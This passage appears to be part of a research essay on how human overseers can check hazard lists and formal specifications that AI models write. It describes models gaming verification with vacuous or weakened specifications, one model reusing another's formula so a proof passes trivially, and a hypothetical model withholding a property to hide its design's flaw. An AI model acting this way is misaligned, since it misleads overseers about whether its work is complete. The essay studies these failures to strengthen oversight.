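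The same paper shows how human judges can accept irrelevant loss scenarios. GPT-4o's prompt for the wheel brakes included hazards from other systems in the Handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios GPT-4o wrote concerned those systems. One described a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve a particular command, but a scenario about a satellite doesn't help someone design aircraft brakes.

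A second approach is to look for evidence beyond expert judgment. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) links generated scenarios to incident reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. If something similar has already happened, the scenario is probably worth keeping. But a scenario with no matching report may be either nonsense or the first warning of a new kind of accident, and an overseer would most want a stronger model's help with new kinds of accidents.

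For medical devices, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes that experts treat everything a model writes as a candidate. They would inspect the evidence behind each item before accepting it, and record their decision and the reason. A later reviewer could then reopen a rejected item after an accident or a design change. The record documents the proposed items well, but it can't include hazards that neither the model nor the experts raised.

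### What a long list does to its reviewer

At five minutes each, reviewing the 320 loss scenarios for a system with 20 commands takes almost 27 hours. The reviewer may then have little time or patience left to look for what is missing.

Siddique argues that the harm goes further, because a plausible list shapes what its reader can think of. She tends to search within the model's categories, spends most of her time checking its items, and doubts any hazard that she finds and the model didn't. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. Siddique puts these effects into a formula for the share of hazards found when one person reviews a model's list:

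share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × s × q_h

Here q_AI is the share the model finds alone, q_h is the share the person would find alone, and s is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after the four effects. Siddique assumes factors of 0.8 for the narrowed categories, 0.3 for the time left for independent search, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule, which multiply to give an s of about 0.1. If the model finds 65% alone and the person would find 85% alone, together they find only 68%. By this formula, the model would have to find about 84% alone for the two together to match the person working without it (Siddique's figure of 74% doesn't follow from the paper's numbers).

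Siddique says nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, so the 68% figure is only illustrative. The best empirical evidence Siddique cites is an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the question of how engineers check model-written analyses to future work.

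Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work and advises teams to choose one for each task in a project. With the same kind of assumed values, the person and the model together find the most hazards, about 90%, when the person writes her own analysis first and then asks the model for gaps. But that result assumes that the person is the better analyst. For a weak overseer who would find only 30% of the hazards alone, the formulas give about 52% if she goes first and the model builds on her list, and 66% if she reviews the model's list. If the two work separately and then merge their lists, the figure is about 71%, even after allowing for shared blind spots.

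## Language models writing specifications for programs

Hazard lists are hard to grade because nobody has the true list to compare them with. With programs, researchers can partly avoid this problem by breaking a working program on purpose and checking whether the model's specification rejects the broken version. They only need to know that the broken version is wrong, not every property the program should have.

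### Preconditions and postconditions

The specification of a single function usually has two parts. A precondition is a statement that must be true of the inputs before the function runs, and a postcondition is a statement that must be true of the result afterwards. *SpecRL*, the method for training models to write specifications, uses the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list:

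- Precondition: the list is not empty.
- Postcondition: the result is at least as large as every number in the list.

The verifier proves that whenever an input x meets the precondition, the function's output y meets the postcondition. In symbols, the specification allows the pair (x, y) if

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

A working function passes this check, but so would many broken ones. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the specification allows the right answer, 5, but also allows 100. For an empty list it allows any output, because an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. The actual function returns −1 for an empty list, but a program that returned 99 would also pass. Dropping the precondition and adding two clauses closes both gaps: the result for a non-empty list must be a number from that list, and the result for an empty list must be −1.

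In the extreme case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that it constrains nothing and the proof still succeeds. The postcondition "true" holds for every result, so every function satisfies it. A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect because it leaves the verifier with no case to check.

Specifications that pass a verifier but have no postcondition are common in practice. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java functions, written by six language models and two older automatic tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 1,888 cases the output was the original program with no specification.

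Houdini, one of the older tools, fills in templates to produce candidate properties and then deletes every candidate that the verifier refutes. It had the highest pass rate, 94% on one of the two benchmarks. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulated. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

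An overseer doesn't need to understand the program to see at a glance that a postcondition is missing, or to expose an impossible precondition by trying the specification on one ordinary input. It is much harder to notice that a postcondition rules out only some wrong results.

### Counting the errors a specification rejects

A mutant is a deliberately altered program or output. Researchers use mutants to grade a specification as follows:

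1. Run a trusted program on a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Check that the specification accepts all of these correct input-output pairs.
3. Make mutants, either by changing the outputs or by changing the program's code (for example, by deleting a line or replacing < with ≤).
4. Check each mutant against the specification.
5. Divide the number of mutants that the specification rejects by the number tried.

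Papers call the share of mutants that a specification rejects its completeness. This measured completeness is weaker than full completeness, because a specification that rejects every mutant may still accept errors that no mutant contained.

GPT-4's specification for the elements that two arrays have in common makes a good worked example. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and it forbids repeats. Suppose the arrays are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the correct result is 2, 3. Four altered results might fare like this:

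| Altered result | Error | GPT-4's specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | An element is repeated | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 5 | 5 is not shared, and 3 is missing | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| (empty) | Both elements are missing | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification scores 50%. Lahiri's repaired version, which replaces "implies" with "if and only if", scores 100%. But if the tester had thought of only the first two mutants, GPT-4's version would have scored 100% too.

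In the full set this specification comes from, automated tests of this kind found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copy-paste errors. So the method can catch errors that careful reading misses, at least for short functions.

The repair also makes the proof harder. Amaral and colleagues point out that the verifier now needs an extra loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant is that every shared element found so far is already in the result. The weaker property can be proved without it, so a model that only has to get its proof accepted can save work by specifying less.

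### Three scores for one function

Misu and colleagues show how hard a mutant score can be to interpret, using a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character alone. FormalBench, an existing benchmark, has a score called the Completeness Rate, which is the share of altered programs for which verification fails. With 33 mutants of this function, three specifications scored as follows:

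| Specification | Completeness Rate |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| Written by a language model; flawed but verified | 0.36 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

The scores put the specifications in the right order, but the lowest and highest scores are misleading. The empty specification can't reject anything, yet it scores above zero because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in some of the altered code, and the benchmark counts every failed proof as a detected error. The exact specification scores below 1 because two of the 33 mutants behave exactly like the original.

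The model's specification has a precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too loose. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" that the function handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would pass. For capitals, the specification allows any result. Removing the unnecessary precondition raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, which is too small a change to show that one of the two faults has been fixed.

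Without examining the remaining 6% of mutants (altered programs), an overseer who sees a score of 0.94 can't tell whether they are harmless or point to a missing property. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 mutants that their specifications had failed to catch. They found that 157 behaved like the original program and 77 revealed real weaknesses in the specifications, and they couldn't classify the other 50. This took one person eight hours for 24 short files, and that person could understand what every program was for.

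Misu and colleagues propose scoring the precondition and the postcondition separately, each for correctness and completeness. They count a postcondition as adequate if it accepts at least three quarters of the correct results and rejects at least three quarters of the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications met this fairly modest standard. Another 18.9% accepted every correct result but rejected fewer than a quarter of the altered ones. The measure is rough. When two doctoral students judged 100 specifications by hand, the scores matched their judgments on 67.

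### The pull towards weaker properties

*SpecRL* shows how training on successful proofs can teach a model to leave properties out. The model receives 0.05 points for producing readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the proof succeeds, and up to 0.50 for the share of altered outputs that its specification rejects. Without further rules, the postcondition "true" would receive 0.50, because it compiles and verifies, while a stronger specification whose proof failed would receive only 0.20. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for trivial specifications, or for attempts that change the program or assume what they should prove.

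The researchers tested the method on 232 contest programs that they had kept out of training. Specifications from their largest model, with seven billion parameters, rejected 18.2% of the altered outputs before this training and 24.3% after it, so most of the errors still got through. The share of the model's answers that passed verification nearly doubled, to 10.4%. On the same programs, specifications from GPT-5.1, a far larger general model, rejected 19.6% of the altered outputs, and 11.1% of its answers passed verification.

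Stronger specifications also verified more often because, when one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's specification, not its code. Suppose a program calls a function to find the largest number in a list and then needs that number's position. If the function's specification doesn't require the result to be in the list, the verifier can't prove that a position exists, so the program fails to verify.

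This is one way to discover an omission without looking for it, but it works only when another part of the verified system depends on the missing property. In the water plant, it would probably reveal a missing property that the pump controller needs from the flow sensor, but it would not reveal one that matters only to the people who drink the water.

A reference specification from the *SpecRL* benchmark has the familiar fault of allowing wrong answers. The function should report whether a named item is in a list, but the specification requires only that the item be there if the answer is yes. A function that always answers no therefore satisfies it. The specification rejected two of eight altered answers.

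A rival training method rewards models for beating the reference specification. A model trained this way added a requirement that the answer be yes if the first item matches. This earned full marks, so further improvement would not have raised its score, even though the specification still missed matches later in the list and rejected only five of the eight altered answers. The model trained with *SpecRL* required the answer to be yes exactly when a match exists, and its specification rejected all eight. Grading against a reference has the same drawback as grading hazards against an expert's list.

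Rewarding only rejection doesn't work either. When the researchers removed the points for a successful proof, a smaller model rejected more altered outputs than before, but its proofs succeeded less often than they had before any of this training. Misu and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they gave coding agents their scores as feedback. The share of tasks for which OpenAI's Codex wrote adequate specifications rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code also improved, but the share of its specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the easier benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the harder one. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the strength target but failed verification.

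More failed proofs may indicate a better list of properties. If an overseer accepts only work whose proofs all pass, and never asks which properties the model dropped to make them pass, she encourages the model to drop more.

### How often correct specifications are also complete

The functions in these benchmarks mostly come from exercises and contests. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) instead uses 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects, averaging about 30 lines each. A model's set of postconditions counts as correct if the working function satisfies it throughout the project's tests, and as complete if the set also rejects every mutant, meaning every version of the function with a defect introduced. Each function has about 24 mutants, some generated by fixed rules and others by a language model asked to introduce defects.

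| Model | Correct, one attempt | Also complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Also complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

On a single attempt, Claude wrote correct sets more often than GPT-5, but two thirds of them were incomplete, compared with about half of GPT-5's. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The figures for five attempts overstate the models' ability, because one complete set among the five counts as a success, and an overseer without the mutants couldn't tell which set was complete.

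Zhang and Zhai looked at 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had failed to reject a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions didn't fully specify the returned value. One function, for example, computes the distance between two points. Claude required the result to be a decimal number, to be at least zero, and to be zero exactly when the points coincide. All of this is true of distances. But one mutant starts its running total at 1 instead of 0, so it puts the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) about 5.1 apart instead of 5, and that result meets all three conditions.

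A reader who knows what distance means could notice from the list alone that the formula is missing. The complete version includes the formula, so it is nearly a second copy of the program. To judge that version, the reader has to know that the formula is correct.

The models did worse when they were given only the code or only the description. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for 29.0% of the functions when it had the code but no description, and for 17.7% when it had the description but no code. Claude wrote them for 23.4% and 15.0%. Working from the description is closer to what an overseer needs, because she wants to know what a design ought to do and can't learn that from a list based on the design itself. The comparison is imperfect, since the descriptions were comments by programmers who had already decided what each function was for.

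Unfamiliar notation explains a good part of the models' incorrect specifications, but much less of the incomplete ones. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% of the errors came from misusing the specification language. A short guide to the language raised the share of Claude's sets that were correct from 62.9% to 81.4%, but raised the share that were complete only from 20.7% to 28.3%.

### Errors that nobody generated

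A set that rejects every mutant of one kind may still miss errors of another kind. Zhang and Zhai tested this by judging completeness with only one of their two kinds of mutant, then trying the other kind on the sets that had passed. In some settings, about a fifth of those sets, averaged over five models, missed at least one of the new mutants. For instance, when the models had both the code and the description of a Python function, 20.6% of the sets that had rejected every model-written mutant missed at least one rule-based mutant. In other settings the figure was below 10%. The averages include weak models with few passing sets, and GPT-5's figures were between about 4% and 19%.

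Adding more mutants of the same kinds makes little difference. For GPT-5, using all of the available mutants instead of 80% lowered the complete share only from 26.2% to 25.5%. Zhang and Zhai reasonably take this as a sign that the measure is stable. But a score can be stable even when the mutants omit a whole class of error, because adding more mutants from the same two sources can't reveal errors that neither source produces.

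Measured completeness therefore always depends on which errors a person or model came up with. To get reference answers for their benchmark, Zhang and Zhai showed the mutants to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, and asked it for postconditions that would reject them. GPT-5-mini succeeded for 66% of the functions in the final benchmark, while GPT-5, which hadn't seen the mutants, succeeded for about a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5-mini could also search the whole project, and the benchmark excludes functions for which even experts couldn't readily write a complete set of postconditions. Still, it suggests that it is much easier for models to write a property that rules out a known error than to come up with the error.

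*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, which fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced verified specifications for 98.2% of 110 short Dafny programs, with up to eight rounds of repair. Each program came with test cases that state the expected results, such as a search for 3 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 returning −1. The verifier had to prove these results from the specification, without using the program's code, so a postcondition that was too weak for the tests would fail.

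This safeguard is useful because it makes an omission produce an error message. It also gave the models access to the test cases while they wrote. People had already decided which behaviours mattered, and the models had to find general statements that covered them. A specification could still pass while omitting a behaviour that no test case covered.

Real bugs are a harder test than mutants because nobody designed them to be caught. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models from 2024 or earlier caught one in eight bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that a well-known older tool had missed. That rate is useful to a programmer who would otherwise have found none of the bugs, but it is far too low for an overseer to rely on a model's list of properties.

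### Specifications that people wrote

Specifications written by people also have faults, and it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. IronSpec, a tool for testing Dafny specifications, has been used on some that people wrote. One of its techniques strengthens the specification without changing the program, for example by replacing "implies" with "if and only if". If the program still verifies, the original specification required less than the program does. Amaral and colleagues report that this technique found two faults in the specifications of 14 methods.

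IronSpec's approach has the advantage that nobody has to invent broken programs. A person still has to judge the result, because a program may do more than anyone requires. If a function happens to return its answers in alphabetical order, a stronger specification that requires this order will verify, but the order belongs in the specification only if someone needs it.

Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs, and on average a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. They then looked closely at 24 randomly chosen files and found five weak specifications, four of which language models had written. One was for a function that adds up the divisors two numbers share, and it required only that the sum be greater than each shared divisor. For 12 and 18, whose shared divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, a program that left out the 1 and returned 11 would pass.

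A person apparently wrote the fifth weak specification, which was for inserting a value into a search tree, where values are kept in order. It required the tree to be in order afterwards but didn't require the new value to be in it, so a program that did nothing would satisfy it. The models made the same sort of mistake. They too described a feature of a correct result but left out what the program was supposed to do.

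Experts working on important software make such mistakes too. Amaral and colleagues cite a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of which came from incorrect or incomplete specifications. This evidence doesn't show whether people or models omit more properties, because the programs differ and nobody seems to have given the same functions to both and scored the results with the same mutants. It does show that a human-written specification shouldn't be treated as the safe default.

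### Model-proposed properties for smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that often control large sums of money, so specialist firms write properties for them by hand. Researchers can compare a model's properties with these. PropertyGPT, a tool that Ye Liu and colleagues described in 2024, finds a property that an auditor wrote for similar code and has GPT-4 adapt it to a new contract. It recovered 80% of the experts' properties. Its properties also detected 26 of 37 known vulnerabilities and past attacks, along with 12 previously unreported flaws, which earned $8,256 in rewards.

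The discovery of 12 new flaws is the most encouraging result, because they were in real code that people had reason to examine. However, the tool missed 11 of the 37 known cases, and it starts from properties that auditors have already written. The results are good evidence that a model can adapt a known kind of property to new code, but the tool would have little to adapt for a design unlike any that auditors have written properties for.

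### What only the user can settle

Every score in these experiments depends on a trusted program or a set of correct answers. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact specification. If the tester trusts the wrong program, the wrong specification will reject every mutant and score 100%, while the right one will fail the method's second step because it rejects the "correct" outputs.

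As Lahiri argues, only the user can say which reading of a request is right. Mutants and tests can stand in for her judgement and save her time. For "remove duplicates", she can decide in seconds by looking at the two answers.

A person who reads almost any benchmark function knows roughly what it is for and can recognise a wrong answer. The functions are also short, and results get worse quickly as functions get longer. When Claude saw only the code, it wrote complete postconditions for 38.8% of functions under 20 lines, 20.6% of those between 20 and 40 lines, and 7.6% of longer ones.

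An overseer can therefore learn more from failures on these tasks than from successes. If a model that can see a 30-line function often fails to specify its main result, she has reason to doubt the list of properties it writes for a water plant. The inference isn't conclusive, because a model might be able to state in plain English that a frozen sensor is dangerous and still struggle to write Dafny. But a perfect score on the benchmarks would mainly show that the model can describe programs people already understand.

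To use mutants on the chlorine controller herself, the overseer would first need a trusted controller, and the only controller she has is the design she is supposed to be checking. If she used that, the score would measure how closely the model's list matches the model's own design, including any dangerous behaviour. She would also have to know which mutants are worse than the original. One that doses 1% more chlorine may be harmless, and one that waits ten seconds longer before trusting a sensor may be an improvement or may poison someone. She could ask the strong model to sort them, but then its judgement of what is dangerous would determine both what goes on the list and how well the list scores.

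## Using a second model to find what the first left out

An overseer who doesn't want to depend on one model's judgement can ask a second model for its own list of properties and compare the two lists. This takes little effort, and she needs no expertise to see that one list contains an item the other lacks. But it only helps if the two models leave out different properties.

Merging lists from two models can greatly reduce omissions if the models tend to miss different properties. If one model has a 2% chance of missing each of 20 relevant properties, its list will be incomplete about a third of the time. If a second, equally good model misses properties independently of the first, the chance that both miss a given property is only 0.04%, and fewer than 1% of merged lists are incomplete. With 100 properties, about 4% are incomplete. But if the second model misses half of the properties the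 first misses, 18% of merged lists are incomplete with 20 properties, and 63% with 100.

### Two models read the same rules

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how often two models turn the same text into the same formal rules. The texts were the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials, and the models had to extract the numerical limits, for example on age or body mass index. The experiment had four steps:

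1. The first model reads the criteria literally and extracts the limits. These become a formula in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
2. The second model reads the same text, without seeing the first model's limits, and extracts its own. Its instructions are to work out what the criteria intend.
3. The second model writes a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. It knows which quantities the first model's formula uses, but not the limits on them.
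4. Dafny tries to prove that the program and the formula give the same answer for every possible patient.

In an earlier version, both models received the same ready-made list of facts instead of the original text. The proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the specifications rejected every mutant. Maji rightly gives this result no weight, because the two models had no opportunity to disagree and both would have missed any criterion the list lacked.

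Agreement was much lower once each model had to read the text for itself. In the table, a "gap" means one model had limits the other lacked, and a "contradiction" means they set incompatible limits on the same quantity. The percentages exclude documents for which a model produced nothing usable.

| First model | Second model | Agreement | Contradiction | Gap | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
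| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

Even two copies of one model disagreed on about 40% of the documents. Their agreement fell from 79% for trials with one to three limits to 15% for trials with eight or more, which suggests that this kind of comparison may work poorly for long specifications.

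Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, because one model had to read literally and the other had to interpret. Some of it is chance, since when Maji ran the experiment three times, only 51% of the documents had the same outcome every time for the newest pair of models. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show which model was right, if either was.

The four pairs agreed on 144 specifications, and 142 of these passed the mutant check. One failure was a set of limits that no patient could meet. In the other, the second model had reused the first one's answer. Passing this check is weak evidence of completeness. Maji made the mutants by altering limits already in the specification, so no mutant could test for a limit that both models had overlooked.

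GPT-4.1-nano wrote the program that reused the first model's formula. The model wrote in a comment that the text contained no numerical limits, but its program called the formula and returned the result. Dafny accepted this because a formula always agrees with itself. Maji found the case by searching each program for the formula's name, and removing it lowered that pair's agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%. It was the only such case in the experiment, but the search would have missed a less direct shortcut.

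The set-up can also miss omissions because the second model's program receives only the quantities in the first model's formula. If the first model overlooks a limit on blood pressure and the second finds it, the second can't use that limit in its program, and Dafny may still prove that the two agree. An overseer would do better to compare the two models' lists of limits directly, whether or not the proof succeeds.

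A direct comparison requires recognising when two items mean the same thing. For one trial, the models gave different names to the same measure of sleep apnoea, so Maji's comparison could match only the limit on body mass index. The trial still counted as an agreement.

### Turning a disagreement into a question

Comparing two formulas is hard for a weak overseer, but she may not have to do it. A program can search for a case that one specification allows and the other forbids, and she then only has to decide whether that case should be allowed.

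For one trial, one model's formula required patients to be at least 18 and the other's required them to be under 18. The formulas disagree about a 30-year-old, and anyone who has read the trial's criteria can say whether that person may take part. For another trial, one model wrote "over 18" and the other "at least 18". These formulas disagree only about an 18-year-old. A search will find that case, but a person skimming both formulas could easily miss the difference.

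The same method can reveal an omission. Suppose the first list for the water controller doesn't cover a stuck flow sensor, but the second does. The search then finds a run in which the sensor sticks, the water stops moving and the pump keeps dosing. The first specification allows this run, the second forbids it, and the overseer can easily tell which is right.

TiCoder, the tool that asks programmers about concrete cases, applies this idea to code. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score each test by how evenly it divides the candidates:

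score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

A test that two programs pass and three fail scores 2/3, while one that all five pass scores 0. The tool shows the user the highest-scoring test, she says whether its result is right, and the tool discards every program that conflicts with her answer. A test that splits the programs evenly removes about half of them whichever way she answers.

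Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the elements two lists share. The tool might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no rules out every program that keeps repeats, without having to state a rule about them.

TiCoder's rise from 40% to 84% comes from a study in which 15 participants each completed three small tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to pick out the correct program, if there was one, from GPT-3.5's suggestions. The 40% is for an assistant without TiCoder, and the 84% is for one that showed participants tests to accept or reject. They also reported less mental effort when using the assistant that showed tests.

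The study is good evidence that concrete questions help, but the conditions were favourable. Fakhoury and colleagues chose two tests for each task in advance, so that each test would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs. The tasks were short functions whose purpose the participants understood. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia.

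How the assistant asked also mattered. A third assistant showed only the input and had participants supply the result themselves. They chose correctly 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One question was about the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. When a user answers wrongly, the tool discards every correct program.

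An overseer of a strong model may also simply agree if the model both finds the distinguishing case and suggests the verdict. It is safer to show her the two outcomes without saying which one each model chose.

The main limitation is that two specifications never differ on a property they both omit. The search finds only behaviours that one specification allows and the other doesn't, so the overseer never gets a question about a dangerous behaviour that both allow. For example, if neither specification covers a frozen sensor, the search won't single out a run where the sensor freezes, even if that run would have alarmed the overseer.

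### Estimating what both lists lack

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates how much of the population the first catch covered. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection, where two reviewers look for defects in the same document.

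It works the same way for lists of properties. Suppose the first lister names 20 properties, the second names 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second lister found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all properties, its 15 must be 60% of the total, so the total is 25. In general, with n₁ and n₂ properties on the two lists and m on both,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

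Together the listers named 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different properties out of an estimated 25, so about two are missing from both lists. This estimate is useful to an overseer who has no full list to compare against, because she only needs to count the properties on each list and the ones that appear on both.

The step from "60% of the first lister's properties" to "60% of all properties" assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose the design really has 40 relevant properties, but neither model can think of 15 particular ones. If the models are independent on the other 25, they can produce the same two lists as before. The estimate is still 25, but 17 properties are missing from the combined list instead of two.

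The estimate can be too low even when the models have no complete blind spot. For example, ten of the 40 properties might be so obvious that both models always name them. If the first model also names ten of the other 30 at random and the second names five, the lists share between 11 and 12 properties on average, which gives an estimate of about 26.

Shared blind spots increase m, the denominator, and so make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, two copies of a model produce identical lists of 20 properties, and the formula gives a total of 20, which implies that none are missing.

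*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes one way this could arise. The models it tested tended to stop after finding a few problems. In files with nine vulnerabilities, they typically found only three or four for most programming languages. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, found 91% of vulnerabilities in C files that had one, but 39% in C files that had nine. If two listers both stop after the most obvious properties, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will suggest that little is missing. These models are fairly old, and an overseer can partly correct for the problem by asking each lister to continue until it repeats itself.

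Mistaken properties, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the three properties that only the second model named are irrelevant, its list shrinks to 12, all of them shared, and the estimate drops from 25 to 20. Someone therefore has to check the items before counting them. If this is done carefully and shared blind spots are the main problem, the estimate is best read as a minimum. The overseer can use it to tell that the merged list is probably incomplete, but a low figure gives her little reason to think the list is complete.

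### Do different authors make different mistakes?

Engineers relied on independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs were very reliable. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

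Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't fully explain them.

One of the shared faults was an omission. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases, and they missed the same one without having talked to each other. Knight and Leveson attributed the omission to a weak understanding of geometry rather than to the requirements document.

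Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that their critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small application, and it didn't conclude that using several versions is useless, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common fault was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

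Programs written by different companies' agents still often shared failures. Among the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and each had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87. Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

A larger experiment had a similar result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30%. So a different model gives a better second opinion than another copy of the first, but that opinion is still far from independent.

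Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An overseer who picks the two strongest models available may therefore be picking two that are unusually likely to miss the same things.

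Newer results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and they were confident in many of the errors they shared. That sample is small, and flawed questions could explain some of the overlap, since a mistaken answer key would mark every model that answered correctly as wrong.

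The Colombian test also shows why an overseer shouldn't let models vote on what goes into a specification. A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If only one model in fifteen lists the frozen sensor, a vote would discard it, but merging the lists would keep it. The merged list will also contain more mistaken properties, so somebody has to judge them, and distinguishing cases make that easier.

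None of these experiments measured how often models omit the same property from a specification. Failing to think of a property is quite different from choosing the same wrong answer from four options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This measure would adapt well to specifications. Researchers could take the properties that at least one model misses and count the share that both miss. They could do this for older designs with well-documented accidents, although, as with WPA2, the models may have read about those accidents.

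### Rewarding a rival for naming omissions

A second model that makes its own list separately can include properties the first didn't know about. A separate list is not enough if the first model deliberately withheld a property, because the second might also prefer to leave it out. One possible solution is to give the first model's list to a rival model and reward the rival for each real omission it finds.

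Suppose the first model leaves frozen flow sensors out of the specification because its design would fail that check. A rival model still gains by naming the missing property. The first model also has less reason to withhold it, since the rival may well expose the gap. Unlike asking the first model what it left out, using a rival doesn't depend on the first model's honesty.

Paying for reports of problems also attracts bad reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people to find security flaws after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Plausible claims of omissions could similarly overwhelm an overseer who can't judge the rival's claims herself.

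Adding more reviewers may not solve this. In the same paper, more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that a single practical test showed didn't exist.

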